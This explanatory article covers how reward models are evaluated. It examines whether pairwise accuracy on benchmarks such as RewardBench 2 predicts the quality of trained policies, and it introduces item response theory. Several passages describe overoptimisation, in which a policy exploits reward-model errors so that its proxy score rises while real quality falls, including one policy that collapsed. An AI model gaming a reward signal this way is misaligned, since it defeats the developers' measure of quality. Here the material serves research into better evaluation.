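# Measuring reward model quality beyond pairwise accuracy with item response theory

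## Reward models and what pair accuracy measures

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. The better people would find the response, the higher the score should be. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among several of its responses. Most benchmarks for reward models report pair accuracy, the share of labelled response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Researchers have begun to ask whether pair accuracy predicts how good a language model trained with the reward model will be. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind educational tests, helps with this question because a preference benchmark is much like an exam taken by reward models.

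### Learning a score from preferences

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this last step the language model is called the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

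Developers need a reward model when no simpler method can check the answer. A program can test whether code runs or a sum is correct, but Wang, He and colleagues point out in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) that general conversation has no such check.

The training data consist of prompts, each with a response that a labeller chose and one that the labeller rejected. Labellers often rank more than two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked between four and nine per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. To turn pairs into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, the formula for two responses y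 and y′ to a prompt x becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the scores means a 50% chance that people prefer y, a gap of one means 73%, and a gap of three means 95%.

In practice a developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token of the response and returns a single number, r(x,y). Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of

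loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This loss is 1.31 when the rejected response scores one point higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher, and 0.05 when it scores three points higher. Because the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's lead grows, training affects the size of the gaps as well as the order.

The labels usually record only which response won. Meta's Llama 2 added a margin to the loss so that strong preferences would produce larger score gaps, but Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns, according to Lambert. Without a margin, a reward model can learn how strong a preference is only from how consistently labellers agree across similar pairs. But labellers often disagree. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% on a well-known set of preferences from Anthropic. They argue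 that one number per response cannot represent a population whose judgements cluster around several values.

A second family, generative reward models, consists of language models that read the responses and write a verdict, often after some reasoning. Pair accuracy applies to them as well.

### Two uses of the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change.

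Policy-gradient training does change the weights. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, as

E over prompts x [ E over y ~ π(·|x) [ r(x,y) ] − λ · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ].

Here π is the policy, y ~ π means that the policy writes the response, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on this movement. The penalty helps to preserve what the policy learned earlier and limits its drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

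A policy-gradient method increases this objective by trial. The policy writes a response, and the update changes the weights in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(y|x).

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. The advantage A is how much higher the response scored than the policy's average on that prompt. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

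The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, called a value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that arrives minus the prediction. PPO also caps how far one batch of samples can move the probability of any token.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no such network. The policy writes K responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its score minus the mean score of the other K − 1.
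- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, also samples a group of responses per prompt. It subtracts the mean of the whole group from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

### The definition of pair accuracy

Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a reward model r on a prompt x as

acc(r) = E over {y, y′} ~ D [ 1{ sign(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) = sign(r_G(x,y) − r_G(x,y′)) } ].

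The ground truth reward r_G is the quality that the reward model should track. D is a distribution over pairs of responses, and 1{·} equals one when the statement in the braces is true and zero otherwise. The accuracy on a set of prompts is the mean of the accuracies on the individual prompts. Nobody can observe r_G directly, so benchmarks replace it with labels from people, checking programs or other language models.

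A reward model's accuracy depends on D, the distribution of pairs it is measured on. In an on-policy pair, both responses are samples from the policy in training. In an off-policy pair, they come from elsewhere, such as another model or a fixed dataset. During policy-gradient training, the reward model scores only on-policy responses to the training prompts, and Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's prompts or responses differ substantially from these. The policy also changes with every update, so even a test set that matches its responses at the start will match them less well later.

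### How the main benchmarks work

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released the first benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench*, in 2024. Each item is a trio of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the category sizes in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) add up to 2,985 trios. The announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) lists four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A trio counts as a win if the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Many of the rejected responses contain a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. This avoids disagreement among labellers, but it also means that the benchmark measures error detection more than agreement with people's tastes. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores as close to saturation, and the best of the five models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B,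 scores 95.0%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that real users had put to chatbots. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it gives the good one the highest score. Random scores would win each of the three comparisons half the time, but they would win all three a quarter of the time rather than an eighth, because the good response's score enters every comparison. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

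The five domains get their good and bad responses in different ways:

- For factuality, two language models judged each response, and the team kept only the labels on which both agreed.
- For precise instruction following, a program checks a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u".
- For mathematics, the team took a majority vote over many sampled answers and then checked every item by hand.
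- For safety, the team applied written rubrics about when a model should refuse, and again checked the items by hand.
- For focus, the bad responses answer a slightly altered version of the question.

Malik and colleagues produced some of the false answers in the factuality domain by telling models to insert subtle errors, while others are mistakes that models made unprompted. Reward models had more trouble with the unprompted mistakes. This matters for the link to training because the mistakes a policy makes during training are also unprompted.

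The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

The final score is the unweighted mean of the domain scores, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts. In the original results, the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on focus and 66.3% on instruction following.

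RM-Bench takes its prompts from the same pool as the first RewardBench and tests whether style misleads a reward model. It has 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad responses that differ in length and formatting, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. The good response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the bad response is more elaborate in the hard ones. In the comparison that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 88.9% on the easy comparisons and 42.1% on the hard ones. The hard score is below chance, so the model preferred the more elaborate bad response more often than not. The best model in the same comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, scores 93.5% on the hard comparisons and 96.0% overall.

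JudgeBench contains 620 pairs of responses to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is objectively correct and the other is not. GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that GPT-4o and the top reward models score only about 64% on it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill-RM* that a language model that consults rubrics and runs checking tools before giving its verdict consistently outperforms ordinary language-model judges on reward benchmarks.

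### What pair accuracy discards

Suppose people rank four responses to one prompt as A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The ranking contains six pairs. The table shows four imaginary reward models, each of which orders all six pairs correctly.

| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C, D | Pair accuracy | Implied chance that people prefer A to B | RLOO advantages for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 of 6 | 73% | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
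| Shifted | 103, 102, 101, 100 | 6 of 6 | 73% | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| Stretched | 9, 2, 1, 0 | 6 of 6 | 99.9% | 8, −1.33, −2.67, −4 |
| Squeezed | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 6 of 6 | 50.2% | 0.02, 0.007, −0.007, −0.02 |

Pair accuracy depends only on the signs of the score differences, so applying a strictly increasing function f to the scores does not change it: f(r(x,y)) exceeds f(r(x,y′)) exactly when r(x,y) exceeds r(x,y′). The function can even be different for every prompt.

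Adding 100 to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which depend only on score differences, or the advantages, where the constant cancels out. It causes problems only when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to keep the highest-scoring responses in a whole dataset.

Stretching the scores, however, can reverse a policy update even though accuracy stays perfect. An RLOO update makes B, the second-best response, more likely with the Even scores, because B scores above the mean of the other three, but less likely with the Stretched scores, because A's very high score raises that mean above B's score. The Squeezed scores give the same update directions as the Even ones but advantages a hundred times smaller, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore their size. The implied preference probabilities also differ widely.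 People may prefer A to B almost always or only slightly more often than not, and we cannot tell from the ranking alone which model is right.

None of this matters for best-of-N selection, since all four models pick A. But pair accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, which does affect best-of-N. A reward model that swaps A and B gets five of the six pairs right, as does one that swaps C and D, but best-of-four selection returns the second-best response with the first model and the best response with the second. RewardBench 2 limits this problem by testing only whether the model picks the top response, and its Ties domain is the only part of the benchmarks above where the size of a gap affects the result.

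Test theory has a term for what is at stake. The predictive validity of a score is how well it predicts the outcome that people use it to forecast. Here the outcome is policy quality, meaning how good the policy's responses are after training or selection, as judged by something other than the reward model that was used. There are grounds for doubt about pair accuracy, since the most accurate judge on a fixed test set need not be the best reward for training, as an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) illustrates. Researchers have proposed three other properties that might predict policy quality better:

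- Discrimination among the policy's own responses is the chance that the reward model scores a better response above a worse one when the policy wrote both.
- Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy samples for one prompt.
- Probability calibration is the agreement between the preference probabilities that the scores imply and the frequencies with which people prefer one response to the other.

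## Does pair accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), one mark of a good benchmark is that reward models with higher scores also produce better policies. To check whether a benchmark meets this standard, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models, train or filter the same policy with each, and judge the resulting responses by some other means. Each reward model supplies one data point, which requires a full training run under policy-gradient training, so most studies use fewer than twenty reward models.

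Studies usually report the results as a correlation. Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation does the same for ranks, so it reflects only whether reward models with higher benchmark scores also produced better policies.

### The first studies, from 2024

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They trained separate reward models for factuality, relevance and completeness, for between a few steps and a few thousand. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness. For every quality and every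 size of T5, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Three other reward models judged the policies, and their accuracies were 77.8%, 69.6% and 70.9%, within a point of the best reward models being tested. Random mistakes by such a judge would mostly average out over the test questions, but a systematic preference for certain phrasings would not. Focusing on the best policy is also a problem. If accuracy made no difference and a researcher compared ten reward models, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten, and the researcher would see a "paradox" the other nine times. Chen and colleagues show their results as three-dimensional plots rather than as a correlation, so it is hard to tell how much the middle of the accuracy range stands out.

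Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, set up a more systematic test. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. One of the ten then played the part of the ground truth reward, the "golden" model, while the other nine served as imperfect stand-ins, or proxies. Every model took its turn as the golden one, which made 90 pairs. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the team optimised it by best-of-N selection and by PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome as

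[ J(π_proxy) − J(π₀) ] / [ J(π_golden) − J(π₀) ],

where J is the mean golden reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two are the policies optimised with the proxy and with the golden model. A value of one means that the proxy worked as well as the golden model would have.

Accuracy on the RewardBench pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, but these correlations are stronger than that. Still, the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. Its mean reciprocal rank under PPO was 0.52, close to the 0.5 it would get by ranking second every time.

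These figures probably overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality, because the ten reward models differed only in how much random label noise they had learned from. Reward models in practice also differ in systematic ways, such as a bias toward long answers. Using the same prompts to measure accuracy and the outcome also favoured accuracy. When the team had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation with PPO results fell steadily. For best-of-N, subject matter also made a difference. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, while accuracy on any other category reached at most 0.34. Under PPO, no category predicted mathematics results well, and the correlation for mathematics accuracy was only 0.15.

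The same paper contains a useful calculation of when accuracy ought to be enough. Suppose the proxy's score is the golden score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with variances σ_r² and σ². Choosing responses for their proxy score then raises the golden score too, but by less. Each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, d points of golden score, where

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

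Wen and colleagues connect d to pair accuracy through an integral, which they solve numerically. The integral also has a simple closed form (own derivation):

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to d = 0.35, 80% to 0.65, and 90% to 0.90. If errors were independent noise, two reward models with equal accuracy would produce equally good results. The experiments did not follow the curve. With one golden model, the golden reward hardly fell however hard the team optimised against the proxies. With another, it declined for nearly all the proxies, including some with similar accuracy. This kind of decline is called overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the quality it should track gets worse. Independent normal noise cannot produce it, because d is never negative, so the proxies must have had errors that optimisation could exploit.

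*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) offers a way to measure such errors by comparing the full distributions of proxy and golden rewards. The usual check compares only their means on held-out prompts, which hides what happens among the highest-scoring responses, the ones that influence the policy most. The paper first standardises the scores, so that reward functions that would rank optimised policies identically count as equal, and then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. It makes this comparison on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 training steps. The method needs a golden reward model and a policy in training, so it can diagnose a reward model but can't replace a benchmark that takes little compute.

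A golden reward model only simulates human judgement. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead. They tuned a language model with nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies through Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

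Frick and colleagues suspect that the response pairs are the problem, because benchmark builders often plant errors in the rejected responses instead of collecting errors that models make on their own. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), therefore uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model that are automatically checked for correctness. On the programming problems in the second part, many reward models eventually picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew, which is overoptimisation on a small scale.

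This study has the most realistic outcome measure of the three because it uses human votes, but its training method limits what we can conclude about PPO. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs. The reward model sorts those pairs in advance and never scores what the policy writes later, so the policy has less chance to find and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

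### RewardBench 2: best-of-N against PPO

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark against both uses of a reward model. The starting policy in both cases was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

For best-of-N, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average task score of the responses it selected. Scores in the factuality domain predicted the results best, and scores in the mathematics domain were especially informative about mathematics and programming tasks. The team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy because stronger models gave mostly correct responses, which left the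 reward models little to choose between.

For PPO, the team trained the policy with 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tasks. They reported the best checkpoint from a range of training settings. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version of the same model trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

The paper sorts the 17 reward models into "on-policy" and "off-policy" groups, terms that here describe the reward models rather than the responses. An on-policy reward model starts from the same model family as the policy, and its training data cover the same kind of prompts that PPO uses. An off-policy one fails at least one of these conditions. Three of the five off-policy models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the other two were trained only on a different preference dataset. The team deliberately made three on-policy models bad by training them on flipped labels.

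| Group | Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On policy, strong | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| On policy, weak | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Off policy | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Within the strong on-policy group, the Spearman correlation of the RewardBench 2 score is 0.61 with the best-of-16 result and −0.33 with the PPO result (own calculations from the published scores). The negative sign is weak evidence, because all nine PPO results lie within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy, at 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score in the group. The lack of a clear positive correlation with PPO results is not specific to RewardBench 2. The paper also gives these reward models' scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts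 of PPE, and their correlations with the PPO results range from −0.44 to 0.10 (own calculation).

Adding the off-policy models makes the contrast between best-of-16 and PPO much sharper. Leaving out the three bad reward models, the correlation across the remaining 14 is 0.67 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO (own calculation). The three reward models built on Llama take the top three places on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 selection, but the last three under PPO. PPO with the top scorer on the benchmark (72.6) raised the policy's score from 54.1 to only 54.5.

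Malik and colleagues reran PPO with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model family instead of downloading the reward model. They do not establish why the family matters. One possible explanation is that a reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's, as Razin and colleagues show.

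### New measures and their own track records

Three later studies introduced a new measure and reported that it predicts policy quality better than existing ones.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative reward models, which write a rationale before their verdict, with similar pair accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B picks the right response 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, and their scores on two other benchmarks are also within a point of each other. The team used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's response with a fixed response from another model, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The reward climbed steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on eight benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

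Label accuracy counts a reward model's verdict as correct even when the reason for it is wrong. For example, a model may prefer a comforting answer to a cold one because it has bullet points, rather than because it is kinder. To measure how often this happens, the team used Gemini-3-Pro, a language model from Google, to compare the reward models' rationales with reference rationales. By this comparison, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 rested on the wrong reasons, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The team then defined the F-Score as the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale are right. Across the reward models in the study, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.366 with the policy's average result, while the F-Score had one of 0.947. The correlations were 0.382 and 0.924 on RewardBench 2, and 0.220 and 0.963 on the human preferences in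 PPE.

The published scores are consistent with these correlations if the analysis covers seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for much of the gap between label accuracy and the F-Score. Without it, the correlation for label accuracy on HelpSteer3 rises to 0.81, and the one for the F-Score falls slightly, to 0.90 (own calculation). The correlations become 0.66 and 0.81 on RewardBench 2, and 0.65 and 0.92 on PPE. The F-Score still has the higher correlation on all three, but label accuracy no longer looks nearly useless. The six remaining reward models are two Qwen3 models and four versions that Lai and colleagues trained from them. Two of these versions were trained to give rationales that match the references, which is what the F-Score rewards.

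Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures in their own languages. As in most of RewardBench 2, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The team used GRPO with 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy that Malik and colleagues had used, and tested the resulting policies on tasks about cultural knowledge and customs. They report r², the share of the variation in the policies' results explained by a linear fit to the benchmark scores. It was above 0.6 for CARB (r of at least 0.77) and below 0.1 for M-RewardBench, a machine translation of RewardBench (r less than 0.32 in size).

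CARB scores are accuracies too, so this result favours accuracy, even under policy-gradient training. The two benchmarks differ in subject matter. CARB and the outcome tasks both cover culture, while M-RewardBench tests general abilities in translation. The comparison gives a developer who cares about cultural knowledge a good reason to use CARB, but it doesn't show that CARB would predict how well a policy writes code.

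The weakest of the three cases is *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark for individual tastes made up of pairs in which both responses are good but only one meets a particular user's wishes. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried six reward models on a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and had a larger language model grade the results against each user's wishes. Spearman's correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks for personal preferences. They describe this in the abstract as a "significantly higher correlation", yet the reward model with the lowest accuracy on the new benchmark produced the second-best results in both settings.

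Ma and colleagues defend the ranking with confidence intervals of about three percentage points on each reward model's accuracy. The width of those intervals depends on the number of response pairs, around a thousand per subject area. More pairs would narrow them, but the correlation would still be calculated from six reward models.

Papers that propose a measure tend to find that it predicts policy quality best, as the CARB, F-Score and Personalized RewardBench papers all did. This can happen without any cheating, because a team that cares about culture will choose cultural tasks as the outcome, and a team with a new training method will include its own reward models. Malik and colleagues are an exception, since they report at length where their own benchmark fails. They also ran five benchmark scores on the same 17 reward models and found that every pair of scores correlated at 0.89 or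 more. Scores that agree so closely cannot differ much in how well they predict anything, at least over so wide a range of reward models. An independent comparison of all the rival measures on one set of reward models and policies would settle more than another benchmark validated by the team that proposed it.

### From a weak correlation to an invalid measure

A valid test can correlate weakly with an outcome if the measurements are noisy or if the test-takers are too similar or too few. A correlation of 0.3 therefore doesn't prove that pair accuracy measures the wrong thing, which test theory would call a lack of validity.

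Noise is a matter of reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that is not measurement error. Noise in either variable pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect known as attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave the formula in 1904:

r_observed = r_true · √(R_x · R_y).

Here R_x is the reliability of the benchmark score and R_y is the reliability of the measure of policy quality. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will on average be 0.8 · √0.30 ≈ 0.44. A reader who squares this figure would think that accuracy explains about a fifth of the variance in policy quality, when it actually explains almost two thirds.

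RewardBench 2 scores appear reliable. Given the number of prompts in each domain, a typical overall score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, while the scores of the nine strong on-policy reward models have a standard deviation of 5.9. This puts the reliability near 0.95 (own calculation), though the estimate accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong labels. Wen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that measuring accuracy more precisely would help little. When they used five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation of accuracy with the outcome rose only from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

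The policy scores look much less reliable. Malik and colleagues list the same base model, preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data for two of the nine strong on-policy reward models. Their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap of 0.8 points, while the highest and lowest of the nine scores are only 1.2 points apart. Two of the Llama-based reward models also match each other on these settings, and their policies differ by 1.3 points. If the first pair's gap is all error, it implies an error variance of 0.32, which is more than the total variance of the nine scores, 0.15 (own calculation). Two pairs give only a crude estimate, and some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the reward models. Even so, the nine PPO results may contain almost no information about which reward model is better, in which case even a valid benchmark could not predict them.

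The PPO results in Personalized RewardBench also look unstable. Training with one of the reward models raised the policy's score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered its score on questions about society from 0.14 to 0.02. Swings this large suggest that training, which had no KL penalty, failed in some cases.

The second problem, range restriction, arises when a study covers only part of the range of ability. Height would predict success at basketball poorly in a sample of professional players, who are nearly all tall. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and u is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full group, then

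r_narrow = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²).

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the spread is half as large, and to 0.32 when it is a quarter as large.

In RewardBench 2, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends heavily on which reward models are included. Pearson's correlation is −0.26 among the nine strong on-policy models, but 0.88 when we add the three trained on flipped labels (own calculation). The first figure is more relevant to a developer choosing among good candidates, and the second to one who might accidentally use a broken reward model. Range restriction does not fully explain the drop, because by the formula a correlation of 0.88 should shrink only to about 0.5 in the narrower group. It probably shrank further because the relationship isn't linear. PPO results rise with the benchmark score at the low end and then level off, as Malik and colleagues observe,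 so higher scores beyond that point don't predict better results.

Reporting the best checkpoint may partly explain why the results differ so little. It hides any decline late in training, and a reward model with exploitable errors would cause such a decline.

Finally, a correlation computed from only a few reward models is imprecise. To get a 95% confidence interval for a correlation r across n reward models, one converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both ends back. With eight reward models and an observed correlation of 0.7, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.94, so the data would be compatible with anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one. The interval around an observed 0.7 excludes a true value of 0.3 only with 16 or more reward models.

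The table applies this formula to the studies above. The formula is only approximate for Spearman's correlation. It also assumes that the reward models are independent, so it understates the uncertainty when several come from the same base model.

| Study and measure | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
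| The same, strong on-policy models | Best-of-16 | 9 | 0.61 | −0.09 to 0.91 |
| The same, strong on-policy models | PPO | 9 | −0.33 | −0.82 to 0.43 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CARB | GRPO | 17 | at least 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91, at 0.77 |
| The same, M-RewardBench | GRPO | 17 | below 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69, at 0.32 |
| Lai and colleagues, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 | PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| The same, F-Score on HelpSteer3 | PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
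| Ma and colleagues, Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The table omits Wen and colleagues' study because its 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so the formula would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### Which findings survive

The evidence is strongest for a link between accuracy and the results of best-of-N selection. It comes from 113 reward models, and Wen and colleagues found the same link with a different policy and judge. The link makes sense because both the benchmark and best-of-N selection require the reward model to pick a good response from a fixed set. However, the 113 models vary widely in quality, and we should expect a lower correlation among models of similar quality.

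For policy-gradient training, accuracy is good at identifying bad reward models. The three reward models trained on flipped labels scored lowest on RewardBench 2 and produced worse policies than all nine strong on-policy models. The worst of the three lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, a drop large enough to be clear without detailed statistical analysis.

The evidence does not support the reverse claim that, among good reward models, higher accuracy leads to worse policies. The −0.33 correlation within the strong on-policy group comes from results that barely differ, and the accuracy paradox relies on a judge no better than the models it judged. Frick and colleagues used the most trustworthy outcome, but their negative correlation covers only the top few of nine reward models, so the sample is small and the range is narrow. Their result is a reason to doubt the older RewardBench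 rather than accuracy in general.

The off-policy result is the best evidence that a benchmark score can be invalid for PPO, not just imprecise. Among the 14 reward models that are not deliberately bad, those five have five of the seven highest scores on RewardBench 2, but they gave the five worst policies. If group membership had nothing to do with the PPO result, the chance of those five giving the five worst policies would be 1 in 2,002 (own calculation). The average gap between the groups is 3.6 points, well above the differences between near-twins. More prompts or cleaner labels would not fix the problem, because the result depends on the relation between the reward model and the policy, which a score that ignores the policy cannot capture.

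Lai and colleagues found a similar result on a smaller scale with two reward models of equal label accuracy. The policy trained with one improved, while the policy trained with the other collapsed. Because each reward model was used to train only one policy, the comparison doesn't show how often equally accurate reward models produce such different policies. The hypothesis that the F-Score generally predicts policy quality better than accuracy does still needs to be tested on reward models that its inventors did not train.

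CARB still shows that accuracy can predict the outcome of policy-gradient training when the benchmark's questions resemble the tasks that matter. It probably predicts that outcome better than M-RewardBench does, but this is less certain because the two intervals overlap. Personalized RewardBench has not yet been shown to predict anything, because a correlation of 0.37 across six reward models could easily arise by chance.

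## Item response theory: ability, difficulty, discrimination and information

Pair accuracy gives every item in a benchmark the same weight, and a reliability figure summarizes the whole benchmark's precision in one number. Item response theory models the chance that a particular test-taker, here a reward model, answers a particular question correctly, so it can show which questions help tell reward models apart. The review *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that large school studies such as PISA rely on the method.

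### From one question to a curve

An item in a preference benchmark is a prompt with a good response and a bad one. In item response theory, we assume that each reward model has an ability θ, which we can't observe directly, and that a model with a higher θ is more likely to choose the good response. Plotting this probability P against θ gives the item's characteristic curve, which is usually S-shaped.

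The simplest formula for the curve comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

P = σ(θ − b).

Here σ is the same function that turns score gaps into preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model, and b is the item's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a right answer. The chance is 73% if ability is one point above the difficulty and 27% if it is one point below. Ability and difficulty therefore lie on the same scale.

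The chance P makes more sense as the share of reward models with ability θ that get the item right than as the share of repeated attempts that succeed. Most reward models give a response the same score every time, so repeating the attempt would not change the result. A generative reward model is an exception because it can sample a new verdict on each attempt.

Rasch's formula makes all curves equally steep. The two-parameter logistic (2PL) model drops this restriction:

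P = σ(a(θ − b)).

The item discrimination a sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability near the difficulty b, where the slope is a/4. If a is 0.5, a test-taker one point below the difficulty has a 38% chance of answering correctly, and a test-taker one point above it has a 62% chance. If a is 2, their chances are 12% and 88%. Item discrimination is a property of a question, not a reward model's skill at telling good responses from bad ones.

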